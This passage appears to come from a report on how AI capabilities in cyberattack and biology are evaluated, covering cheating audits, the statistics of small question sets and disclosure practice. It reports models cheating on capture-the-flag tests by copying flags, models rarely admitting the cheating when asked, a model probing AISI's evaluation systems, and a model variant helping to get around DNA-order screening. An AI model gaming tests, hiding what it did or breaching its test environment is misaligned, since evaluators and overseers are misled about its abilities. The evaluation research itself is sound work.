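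A failed flag check is also ambiguous, because a model that completes 31 of 32 steps gets the same zero as one that does nothing, although a skilled person could finish the first model's work. Evaluators therefore add milestones. In ExploitBench, these start with reaching the flawed code and crashing the program, and end with running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress, although it never reached the final milestone in 41 tasks. The best models reached it in 20 on average.

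Evaluators should report both the milestones a model reaches and how often it completes the whole attack because, as with partial credit for long procedures, the two can differ widely. A model that gets each of 32 steps right with probability 0.95 and stops at its first failure completes about 15 steps on average but finishes the attack only 19% of the time. The average suggests how much the model could help a skilled person, and the finishing rate shows what it can do alone. Evaluators can't tell from either figure why a model stops. AISI cautions that it may stall because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

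### Copied flags and other false successes

The script in the toy task cannot detect how the model got the flag. The model might find a published solution if it has web access, or it might find the flag in a file that the evaluator forgot to protect.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often models cheat. They gave 22 models web search and 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, then audited the transcript of every attempt. The models passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, but only two without cheating. The open-weight GLM-5.1 passed twelve, including nine without cheating.

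Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. One found it in about 0.3% of all logs, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to definitions, since they count a search for a challenge's name as cheating even if the model never opens a solution. They also gave the models no instruction against cheating at first, then repeated the test with two different instructions.

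| Instruction to the model | Passed | Passed without cheating | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| A rule against cheating | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| A list of banned actions and a threat of automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

The clean success rate rose by eight to ten points when the models were told not to cheat, so they could evidently solve some of the challenges on which they had cheated. The most striking case is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 challenges without an instruction, 8 of them cleanly, but passed 20 with the simple rule and cheated on none. An evaluator who only discarded the cheated passes would have badly underestimated it. It would be better to rerun those challenges with the shortcut closed. However, each model tried each challenge only once per instruction, and differences of up to four challenges could be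 due to chance.

Weaker models may depend more on copying. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that web access raised one agent's success rate on an older set of challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, of which 63 copied the flag and 8 followed a published solution. Generating a new flag for each run, as in the toy task, would have prevented the flag copying, but the agent could still have followed published solutions.

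When the researchers told an agent not to cheat, its success rate fell from 14.44% to 9.44% with GPT-4.1 and from 12.78% to 10.00% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These older models apparently couldn't solve many of the same challenges without cheating. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites another result from the same work, in which the success rate was 14.4% on reused challenges and 6.3% on challenges from live competitions. Copying may explain some of that gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

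#### Catching and preventing them

Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it, and that when asked, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores.

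Reading transcripts is slow, so both groups use a model to help. Kouremetis and colleagues had a model judge read each transcript. A program then searched for suspicious commands and web queries, the judge reviewed again any case it had missed, and a person decided the remaining cases. They added the later stages because the judge often missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111 messages.

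An impossible task makes cheating easier to recognize, because any apparent success must be false. AISI created one by accident when it misconfigured a test. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Other researchers have written impossible programming tasks on purpose, as Kouremetis and colleagues describe, and evaluators could mix a few into a cyber test.

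Preventing cheating is better than detecting it. The strictest instruction in the Cybench study reduced attempts with web cheating from 161 to 25, but attempts in which a model searched its own test system for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Eight of the 22 models still passed at least once by cheating. Cutting off the internet closes the main route for cheating, but a real attacker would have internet access, so the result may understate the danger. For this reason, AISI allows internet access in some tests. In one such test, its monitoring found data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

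With new challenges, evaluators can give a model web access without also giving it published solutions. OpenAI says it built a new version of ExploitBench, covering June to August 2026, because it was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's exposure to old flaws had affected its benchmark results. The protection is temporary, since people will eventually publish solutions to the new challenges too.

### Storing a program that works

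Evaluators can grade answers by running them, without an answer key, but each successful answer becomes part of one. The input that opens note 0 is harmless, but a working exploit for a browser flaw that users haven't yet patched can be used to attack them, and the evaluator has already confirmed that it works. The transcript is hazardous too, because it records how the model built the exploit.

It is better for evaluators to keep both encrypted on a machine with no network connection, and publish only the score and the type of target, than to delete both once the script has recorded a score. After deletion, nobody could check whether the success was genuine. Unlike a recipe for a dangerous substance, an exploit usually becomes less dangerous with time. Once most users have installed the fix, evaluators may be able to show outsiders the evidence, although some machines never get updated.

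### How far biology and chemistry can follow

A computer can check a few answers in biology and chemistry directly, such as whether a DNA sequence encodes a given protein. It can also confirm that the equation for baking soda and vinegar balances, but not that a cake made with them will rise. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

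Evaluators can responsibly run the real experiment only if it is harmless. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 improved a DNA-copying method over several rounds of laboratory work.

Another substitute is the record of what a laboratory did. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real drug discovery and genomics projects. The model receives the records the laboratory had when it chose its next experiment, then makes its own choice. The grader applies 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's decision. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. This method ties the grade to real events, but it still uses a rubric, and a model could lose points for proposing a better experiment than the laboratory's.

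The closest equivalent to a cyber range is a simulated laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Turner, describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do on its own. In the simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, and design a two-stage assessment to check its first results. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without guidance after the start. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

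The machines in a cyber range run real software, so an exploit that works there has worked on the actual program, but a simulated laboratory can only apply the rules its designers wrote. A yoghurt simulator with no rule that heat kills bacteria would pass a recipe that adds live yoghurt to milk at 85 °C. It would also fail a good recipe that uses a dried starter if its rules allowed only live yoghurt as a source of bacteria.

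An accurate simulator of a dangerous procedure would also be an answer key, because anyone with a copy could try recipes until one worked. Testing with harmless organisms avoids that risk, but evaluators then have to argue that success with them predicts success with dangerous ones. Sequitur's simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a high score would be weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same model and a few basic instruments.

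## What small question sets can show

A script that compares a captured flag with the correct one makes almost no grading errors, but the score still depends on which questions the evaluators happened to ask. Hazardous question sets are usually small, so a tampered model can look harmless or dangerous by chance.

Kaunismaa and colleagues used eight chemical weapons tasks. RAND's biology set has 48 questions, TroubleshootingBench scores models on 52, and World-Class Biology had 70 when Wallace and colleagues ran it on gpt-oss. Dev and colleagues attribute the small size of expert sets to cost, since specialists have to write the questions and grade sample answers. Secrecy also keeps the sets small, because evaluators can't ask the public for questions.

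### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that evaluators could have asked. The aim is to estimate the model's true accuracy $p$ on that larger set. If each answer earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance of a single score is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

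$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When $n$ is large, the measured accuracy lands within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. With 52 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{52}} \approx 14 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 36% to 64%. With 70 questions the margin is 12 points, and with eight it is about 35. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

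Scores that allow partial credit usually vary less than right-or-wrong scores, which makes the margin of error somewhat smaller. But experts choose hazardous questions deliberately, not at random. The margin reflects how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions, not whether the experts chose the right subjects.

### Comparing two models

Suppose tampering raises a model's true accuracy from 45% to 55%. If the evaluators ask the original and the tampered model different questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

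$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

With 52 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 9.8 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, here 19 points, so the evaluators would probably miss a true difference of 10 points.

To work out how many questions they need, they have to choose the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting a difference $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

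$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.495}{0.1^2} \approx 390$$

questions for each model. With 52 each, the evaluators could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points.

Some real differences are that large. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did significantly better on TroubleshootingBench than the rival open-weight models, both before and after tampering. But they warn that random noise in some of their tests makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable.

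Asking both models the same questions helps, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. What matters then is how often the two models get different results. If $g$ is the share of questions that only the tampered model gets right and $l$ the share that only the original gets right, the difference in accuracy is $g - l$, and its variance per question is $g + l - (g-l)^2$. Suppose tampering gains 15% of the questions and loses 5%. The difference is still 10 points, but the variance is 0.19 instead of 0.495, and the evaluators need

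$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.19}{0.1^2} \approx 150$$

questions instead of 390. Pairing doesn't help if the original model refuses everything, since it then scores zero on easy and hard questions alike and there is no shared difficulty to cancel out.

Outsiders who see only two models' total scores can't make a paired comparison. Miller suggests also publishing the correlation between the models' scores, which is enough to calculate the paired standard error and reveals nothing about any one question.

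In Miller's planning example, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. The correct figure is about 730, because the variance of the paired difference should be 1/12, not 1/9. The private sets described here are far smaller than either number.

### Asking each question several times

A model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, which is one reason to collect several answers, as the UK institute does. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the score is

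$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right).$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average randomness in its answers to a single question. More answers per question reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 1/6. For 52 such questions, the margin of error would be 13.6 points with one answer each, 9.3 with five, and 7.8 with an unlimited number.

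Five answers to each of 52 questions (260 in total) therefore give about as much information as single answers to 111 questions. An evaluator who treated all 260 as independent would report a margin of 6 points, which is much too small. RAND's comparison of GPT-4.1 with research assistants has the same limitation. Its 288 scores came from only 48 items, each graded three times by the model and once by each of three assistants. RAND ran the model at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, so the second and third runs added very little information.

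That setting, called the temperature, controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely next one. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove randomness. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 60% chance of being right would then always be right, and one with a 40% chance would always be wrong. In the example above, $V_{\text{between}}$ triples to 1/4, and the margin stays at 13.6 points no matter how many answers the evaluators collect.

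### When the model gets nothing right

The most important claim about a safeguard is that an attack recovered nothing. If a tampered model gets all 52 questions wrong, the standard error formula gives zero, as if it were certain that the model could never answer such a question.

A better approach is to ask which true accuracies could easily have produced this result. If the true accuracy is $p$, the chance of 52 wrong answers in a row is $(1-p)^{52}$, provided the questions are independent. That chance falls to 5% when

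$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/52} \approx 5.6\%.$$

So the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the true accuracy is below 5.6%. For $n$ questions with no successes, this limit is approximately $3/n$. To bring it below 1%, they would need 299 questions with no successes.

A very small question set leaves a model's success rate highly uncertain. gpt-oss failed on all five of OpenAI's cyber ranges, but that result alone is compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on similar ranges. The record of how it failed is better evidence that it was weak at these tasks.

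*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers another way to weigh such a result, which is to compare how likely it would be under two different rates. If $p_u$ is a worrying rate and $p_s$ an acceptable one, the ratio for $n$ questions without a success is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

With 52 questions, a worrying rate of 10% and an acceptable rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio for zero successes is about 0.007, which would be strong evidence against the higher rate. If the worrying rate is only 2%, the ratio is 0.59, and zero successes hardly favours either rate. A set of this size can be used to rule out a large recovery, but it can't be used to distinguish a small recovery from none.

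Grading errors raise the upper limit further. If the judge recognizes only half of the correct answers, the 5.6% becomes 11%. Judges also pass wrong answers, so the evaluators may count a few successes where there were none. If experts check 50 wrong answers and find that the judge failed all of them, its true rate of false passes could still be almost 6%, enough to produce three false successes in 52. The correction for judge error described earlier doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it relies on error rates that are also estimated from small samples.

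### Miller and Bowyer on small samples

Miller recommends calculating margins of error from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this method with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the intervals for smaller tests did so even less often.

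They recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The usual formula takes the standard error at the measured accuracy $\hat p$. Wilson's interval contains every true accuracy $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

so it uses the standard error that each candidate value of $p$ would imply. The table compares the two methods on 52 questions.

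| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 36% to 64% | 37% to 63% |
| 2 | −1% to 9% | 1% to 13% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |

(The last figure is 7% and not 5.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

The disagreement between Miller and Bowyer and colleagues hardly matters for scores in the middle of the scale. But evaluators of a safeguard hope for a score near zero, where the usual method gives an interval that includes negative scores or has zero width. Miller's formulas remain useful for planning a test, but Bowyer and colleagues give better advice for reporting a score from a small private set.

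The two papers also reject bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test's own results. Miller considers it unnecessary in most cases, while Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow for small tests. If a model gets everything wrong, every new sample is all wrong too, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. OpenAI used bootstrapping for gpt-oss's biology scores, and RAND used it too.

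### Showing that a difference is small

A small test that compares a model before and after an attack will often miss a real difference. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states, "Failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." Evaluators sometimes make this mistake when they find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the safeguard held.

Suppose a safeguarded model answers 52 questions before and after an attack. It gains three correct answers and loses two, a net rise of about 2 points. The paired formula gives a 95% interval of about −6 to +10 points. The interval includes zero, so the rise isn't significant, but it also includes a rise of 10 points, which could be alarming.

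To show that a difference is small, evaluators should choose the largest gap they would call "the same" before they run the test, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises. They can then claim equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that distance of zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that a test at the usual 5% level uses the 90% interval.

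Only the upper end of the interval matters here, because an attack that makes the model worse doesn't count against the safeguard. In the example, the upper end is 9 points, so evaluators who had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 5 points could not claim that the safeguard had passed. They would need roughly 240 questions for the safeguard to have an 80% chance of passing if the attack recovers nothing, assuming that the attack still changed the result on about one question in ten.

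Evaluators could still report that the test ruled out a rise of more than 9 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a limit, calculated after the results are known, an exclusion bound rather than a finding of equivalence. If it counted as equivalence, evaluators could make any safeguard pass by choosing the limit to fit the data.

A fixed danger threshold needs the same care. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. With 52 questions, a model would have to score about 48% or lower for evaluators to be confident that its true accuracy was under 60%.

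### Questions that share a source

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But several questions about one protocol take less work to write than questions about different protocols, and TroubleshootingBench has three per protocol. A model with no knowledge of a technique may well fail all three, in which case the second and third add little information.

If each source supplies $m$ questions and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

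$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the factor for TroubleshootingBench is 2, so its 156 questions would be worth 78 independent ones, or 52 at a correlation of 1. OpenAI avoided the problem by scoring models on only one question from each group of three. The 400 questions in Meta's BioProtocol Proxy come from 60 protocols and would be worth only about 104 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5.

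The correlation varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured about 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, but only 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. The score on 100 mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 points between random draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten.

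Miller recommends a version of the standard error that allows for such groups, and found that it could be three times as large as the ordinary one. But a few sources provide too little data to estimate how much sources differ. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on Miller's version were still too narrow on small tests. Qiu estimates the correlation within groups from other data and uses it to widen the interval. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time, while the widened ones did so at least 93% of the time. Evaluators of a hazardous set could estimate the correlation from harmless protocols of the same kind, but they would have to assume that it is similar in the hazardous set.

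The evidence about graders has the same weakness. Kaunismaa and colleagues' judge agreed with experts on 88% of 120 pairs of answers, which suggests a margin of error of about 6 points. But the pairs came from only four tasks. Even a correlation of 0.1 within a task would raise the margin to 11 points, and four tasks are little evidence of how the judge would do on others.

### Picking the best of many attacks

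Evaluators who want the worst case try many attacks and report the one that recovered the most. On a small question set, that attack's score is partly luck. Suppose all 360 altered versions in the first section's example have a true accuracy of 20%, and each answers 52 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 37%. In practice, the versions come from one model and answer the same questions, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

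One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each comparison. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. RAND used it for 20 tests of its automatic graders, which lowered the threshold to 0.25%. For 360 versions the threshold would be about 0.014%, and keeping the same statistical power would take nearly three times as many questions as at 5%. Repeatedly testing one version during its training raises the same problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

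It is better to use one set of questions to choose the strongest attack and another to measure it. New answers to the same questions aren't enough, because the chosen attack may happen to suit those questions. Splitting a private set of 52 questions in half would leave a margin of error of 19 points on the final score, so evaluators might do better to choose the attack using harmless questions and save the whole private set for the final measurement. However, the attack that works best on harmless questions may not recover the most hazardous knowledge.

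Running more attacks strengthens a finding of no recovery less than you would expect from the number of answers. If all 360 versions fail all 52 questions, the evaluators have 18,720 wrong answers, but they have asked only 52 questions, and the limit for any one version is still 5.6%.

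## Publishing results that others cannot fully check

Anyone can recalculate a margin of error from a score and the number of questions. But an outsider needs the questions, the rubrics and the model's answers to check the grades behind the score, and evaluators of hazardous knowledge usually withhold most of these. Some still publish enough for outsiders to repeat part of the work, while others publish so little that readers mostly have to trust the result.

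### What three studies released

RAND's comparison of automatic graders covered school essays, answers to harmful requests and two biology tasks. The biology tasks were the set of 48 questions on laboratory techniques and TwistDNA, in which a model has to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. Dev and colleagues released their code and printed the rubrics for the essays and the harmful requests, but withheld the biology questions and rubrics because of their sensitive content. Outsiders can therefore give the code a fair test by running the same graders on essays, but they can't check whether the biology grades were right.

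Kaunismaa and colleagues published the instructions for their judge and a detailed account of their set-up. They withheld the rubrics, the exact chemical weapons tasks (apart from an example) and the worked examples in several of the instructions. They gave some results by task number, so readers can see that scores vary a great deal between tasks without learning what the tasks are.

Numbered scores like these would let outsiders make the paired comparisons that totals don't allow. But SecureBio reports only summary statistics, because a developer who knew which tasks its model had failed could train the next model on similar ones.

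OpenAI published the original weights of gpt-oss but did not release the versions it had tampered with. Altered weights are more dangerous than any single answer, because anyone who has them can keep generating answers.

| | Dev and colleagues | Kaunismaa and colleagues | OpenAI's study of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions | Withheld | Withheld, apart from an example | Withheld |
| Rubrics for those questions | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
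| Method | Code released | Judge's instructions released, with some examples removed | Described in the paper |
| Judge | Commercial models | Commercial model that refuses unless manipulated | Internal model without safety training |
| Model that wrote the answers | Public | Public models and altered versions of them | Original public, altered versions withheld |

### What another team can repeat

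Researchers use "reproducible" in three senses. They may mean that someone can repeat the computation, regrade the same answers, or repeat the whole study with new questions.

Repeating the computation means running the same judge on the same answers to see whether it gives the same grades. This catches software errors and false reporting. Dev and colleagues set their graders' temperature to zero to make the grades easier to reproduce. They also left out models that reason before answering, partly because many don't allow that setting. That choice may have reduced accuracy, since reasoning improved the matchers described earlier.

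If the rubric is wrong, repeating the computation will reproduce the wrong grades. To find such mistakes, a second expert has to see the answers and regrade them. None of the three studies lets the public regrade the answers to its hazardous questions.

To repeat the study without anyone sharing hazardous material, a second team can write its own questions and rubrics, test the same model and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Open-weight models suit this because any qualified team can get the weights. But if the two teams disagree, they may struggle to find out why. SecureBio and Reflection AI got different refusal rates for gpt-oss-120b even with the same prompts. A team checking OpenAI's results would also have to do its own tampering, and if its attack were weaker, it might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had overstated the model's capabilities.

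Secure hardware lets an outsider confirm a computation without seeing the data, but not judge whether the answer key is correct.

### Storing the answers

An evaluator who deletes every answer after grading removes a hazard, but also makes regrading impossible. A sensible routine keeps the answers for a limited time and controls who reads them:

1. The tampered model and the judge run on a machine with no network connection, and the answers stay there in encrypted form.
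2. Each answer gets a random number. The table of grades uses only these numbers, so it can leave the machine.
3. Software records who opens each answer, when and why. The log is on a separate machine, where the people reading the answers can't edit it.
4. The evaluators choose a deletion date before the test. On that date they destroy the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups.

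The altered weights need the same treatment as the answers, because deleting the answers achieves little if someone can use the model to generate them again. The log can't stop a reader from memorizing an answer or photographing the screen, but it helps narrow down the source of a leak.

Evaluators don't have to keep everything. An outside expert could regrade a random 60 of the 360,000 answers in the first section's example. If the expert agreed with every grade, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the expert would disagree with fewer than 5% of all the grades. The expert has to choose the sample after the grades are final, because otherwise the evaluators could grade those 60 answers with special care. If the evaluators published a hash of all the grades before the sample was chosen, the expert could detect any later changes.

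A simple random sample works badly when correct answers are rare. If the judge passed only 2% of the answers, a sample of 60 would contain about one passed answer, so the expert would learn almost nothing about whether the judge was right to pass them. Sampling the passed and failed answers separately works better.

### Redacting the reasons for a grade

Readers who can't see the answers may still want to know why they passed or failed, but a grader's reason often contains the correction. The example below is a note on a wrong recipe for phosphate-buffered saline.

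| Version | Note |
|---|---|
| Full | Gives 80 g of sodium chloride. That is the amount for the tenfold concentrate. A litre of working solution needs 8 g. |
| Details blacked out | Gives [amount] of [ingredient]. That is the amount for [another product]. A litre of working solution needs [amount]. |
| Error code | Wrong quantity. Fatal. Grader confident. |

Even with the details blacked out, the explanation of a grade lets someone who has the model's answer learn that it contains a wrong amount, and that this amount would be right for a related product. The error code gives the reason for the grade without that clue, but it is also dangerous when combined with the answer. If the recipe has only one error code, the reader knows that everything else in it is correct.

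Evaluators should therefore publish the codes without the answers, preferably only as totals for the whole test. They might report that of 120 failed answers, 50 omitted an essential step, 40 had a wrong quantity and 30 had the steps in the wrong order. A sceptic could see from this that the judge wasn't failing answers over trivial matters. Someone with permission would have to read a sample to confirm that the errors were fatal.

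Readers also need to know how much a redaction matters. SecureBio's rules require it to say whether a redaction materially affects the conclusions. It withholds material that is on BioTIER's list of things it expects models to refuse, or that people it consults from universities, civil society and government consider hazardous. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a public report, but they can't have a result removed for being unfavourable.

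### Deciding who may see what

Evaluators can also give some readers more detail than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three levels of disclosure. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so the tiers reflect the preferences of companies that would have to disclose their own results.

| Audience | What they may see |
|---|---|
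| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, safe example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis, an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| Developer, evaluator and relevant government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

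For a private test, the Forum recommends publishing one example question with any hazardous detail removed, such as the name of a virus. It doesn't mention rubrics, answer keys or graded answers by name. A detailed rubric presumably belongs with the private datasets, while a more general one could be public.

Experts disagreed about how much to say about enhancing a model, which includes fine-tuning. Many wanted to publish this information, and a low score means little if the testers hardly tried to raise it. The Forum suggests giving the public a rough measure of effort, such as the hours spent. For a tampered model, readers could learn a good deal from the number of attacks, the amount of training and the cost, without learning how to carry out the best attack.

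Parts of the guidance fit open-weight models poorly. The Forum would let evaluators share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a fixed period such as 12 months. But a patch doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and waiting a year doesn't make those copies safer. The advice on naming models also conflicts with itself for open-weight models. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, but withholding the name if the results reveal a vulnerability that would significantly increase biological risk. A tampered open-weight model could easily meet both conditions.

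According to the Forum, some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the details private. This is sensible, but the public would then see better evidence for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. Readers might also infer a secret result when a developer suddenly goes silent.

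*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND's centre for biological security decides what to publish from a project. Researchers fill in a form about possible information hazards before the project starts and a longer one within eight weeks of the start, or by the midpoint if that comes sooner. They fill in both again at the end. The final review is especially useful for tests of tampered models, because nobody knows at the start how good the answers will be.

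The researchers score both the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. A study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences counts as intermediate risk, so RAND would publish the results without the methodology or sensitive data. At higher risk levels, RAND would share the results only with people who need them, or not do the research at all. Atanda and colleagues warn that the scale works badly for unlikely catastrophes, because it can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score even though the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They recommend a direct calculation in such cases. This is a serious limitation for hazardous tests, which are mostly about unlikely catastrophes.

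### Access through an independent committee

In a tiered system, someone must decide who counts as trusted. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues gave that job to an outside organization when they published a study of DNA screening in *Science* in October 2025. They had found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA suppliers' safety checks missed. They worked confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity organizations, and published only after suppliers had widely adopted improved checks.

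According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the restricted material. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and software. Approved researchers must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

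Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for permanent storage and review. As far as Microsoft knows, the scheme was the first case of a leading journal formally endorsing tiered access to manage an information hazard.

Under the same arrangement, approved researchers could repeat a test of a tampered model in all three ways. They could rerun the judge on the stored answers, regrade those answers, or study the old questions before writing comparable new ones. The public tier might contain the scores, the abstracted rubric and totals of error codes. The questions and detailed rubrics would need tighter control, and the graded answers and altered weights would need the tightest.

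Microsoft says the scheme allows other scientists to replicate and extend the work. Its announcement explains how the scheme should operate, which isn't evidence that the committee will decide quickly or fairly, or that approved researchers will check anything. Each additional approved reader also increases the risk of a leak. Wittmann and colleagues could wait for a fix before publishing, but evaluators of an open-weight model may have no fix to wait for.

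### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

Developers can also bring in an outside group to run its own tests before a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says this can confirm a developer's safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise that the developer lacks. Outside evaluators usually bring their own questions, so they repeat the study without repeating the developer's grading.

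SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, and published a summary on 2 December.

OpenAI supplied several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model. Some had the full safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Another lacked the biological classifiers, but the model itself could still refuse requests. A "railfree" variant had neither protection and is the closest equivalent to a tampered open-weight model.

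With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens and worse on two others, including World-Class Biology. These scores exclude refused questions. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but had not made a distinct leap in biology.

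One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone get around the safety checks on DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request with their classifiers off, but the first GPT-6.2 variant surprisingly refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still be useful to someone with a harmful sequence.

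After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI responded before release with an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark. The variants with full safeguards had already blocked these requests, but the change still mattered because users might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can turn the classifiers off for trusted customers. Because the same benchmark had exposed the problem, the perfect score is weaker evidence about other requests of the same kind.

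The railfree results would matter most for an open-weight model, because an attacker could train away its refusals. On the same benchmark, the railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for the railfree variant of GPT-6 Astra.

#### Independence and payment

OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of its models, but SecureBio chose the methods. Under its general rules, SecureBio also controls the analysis and the public report. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and does others without payment. It discloses in its public reports which assessments were paid for, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results.

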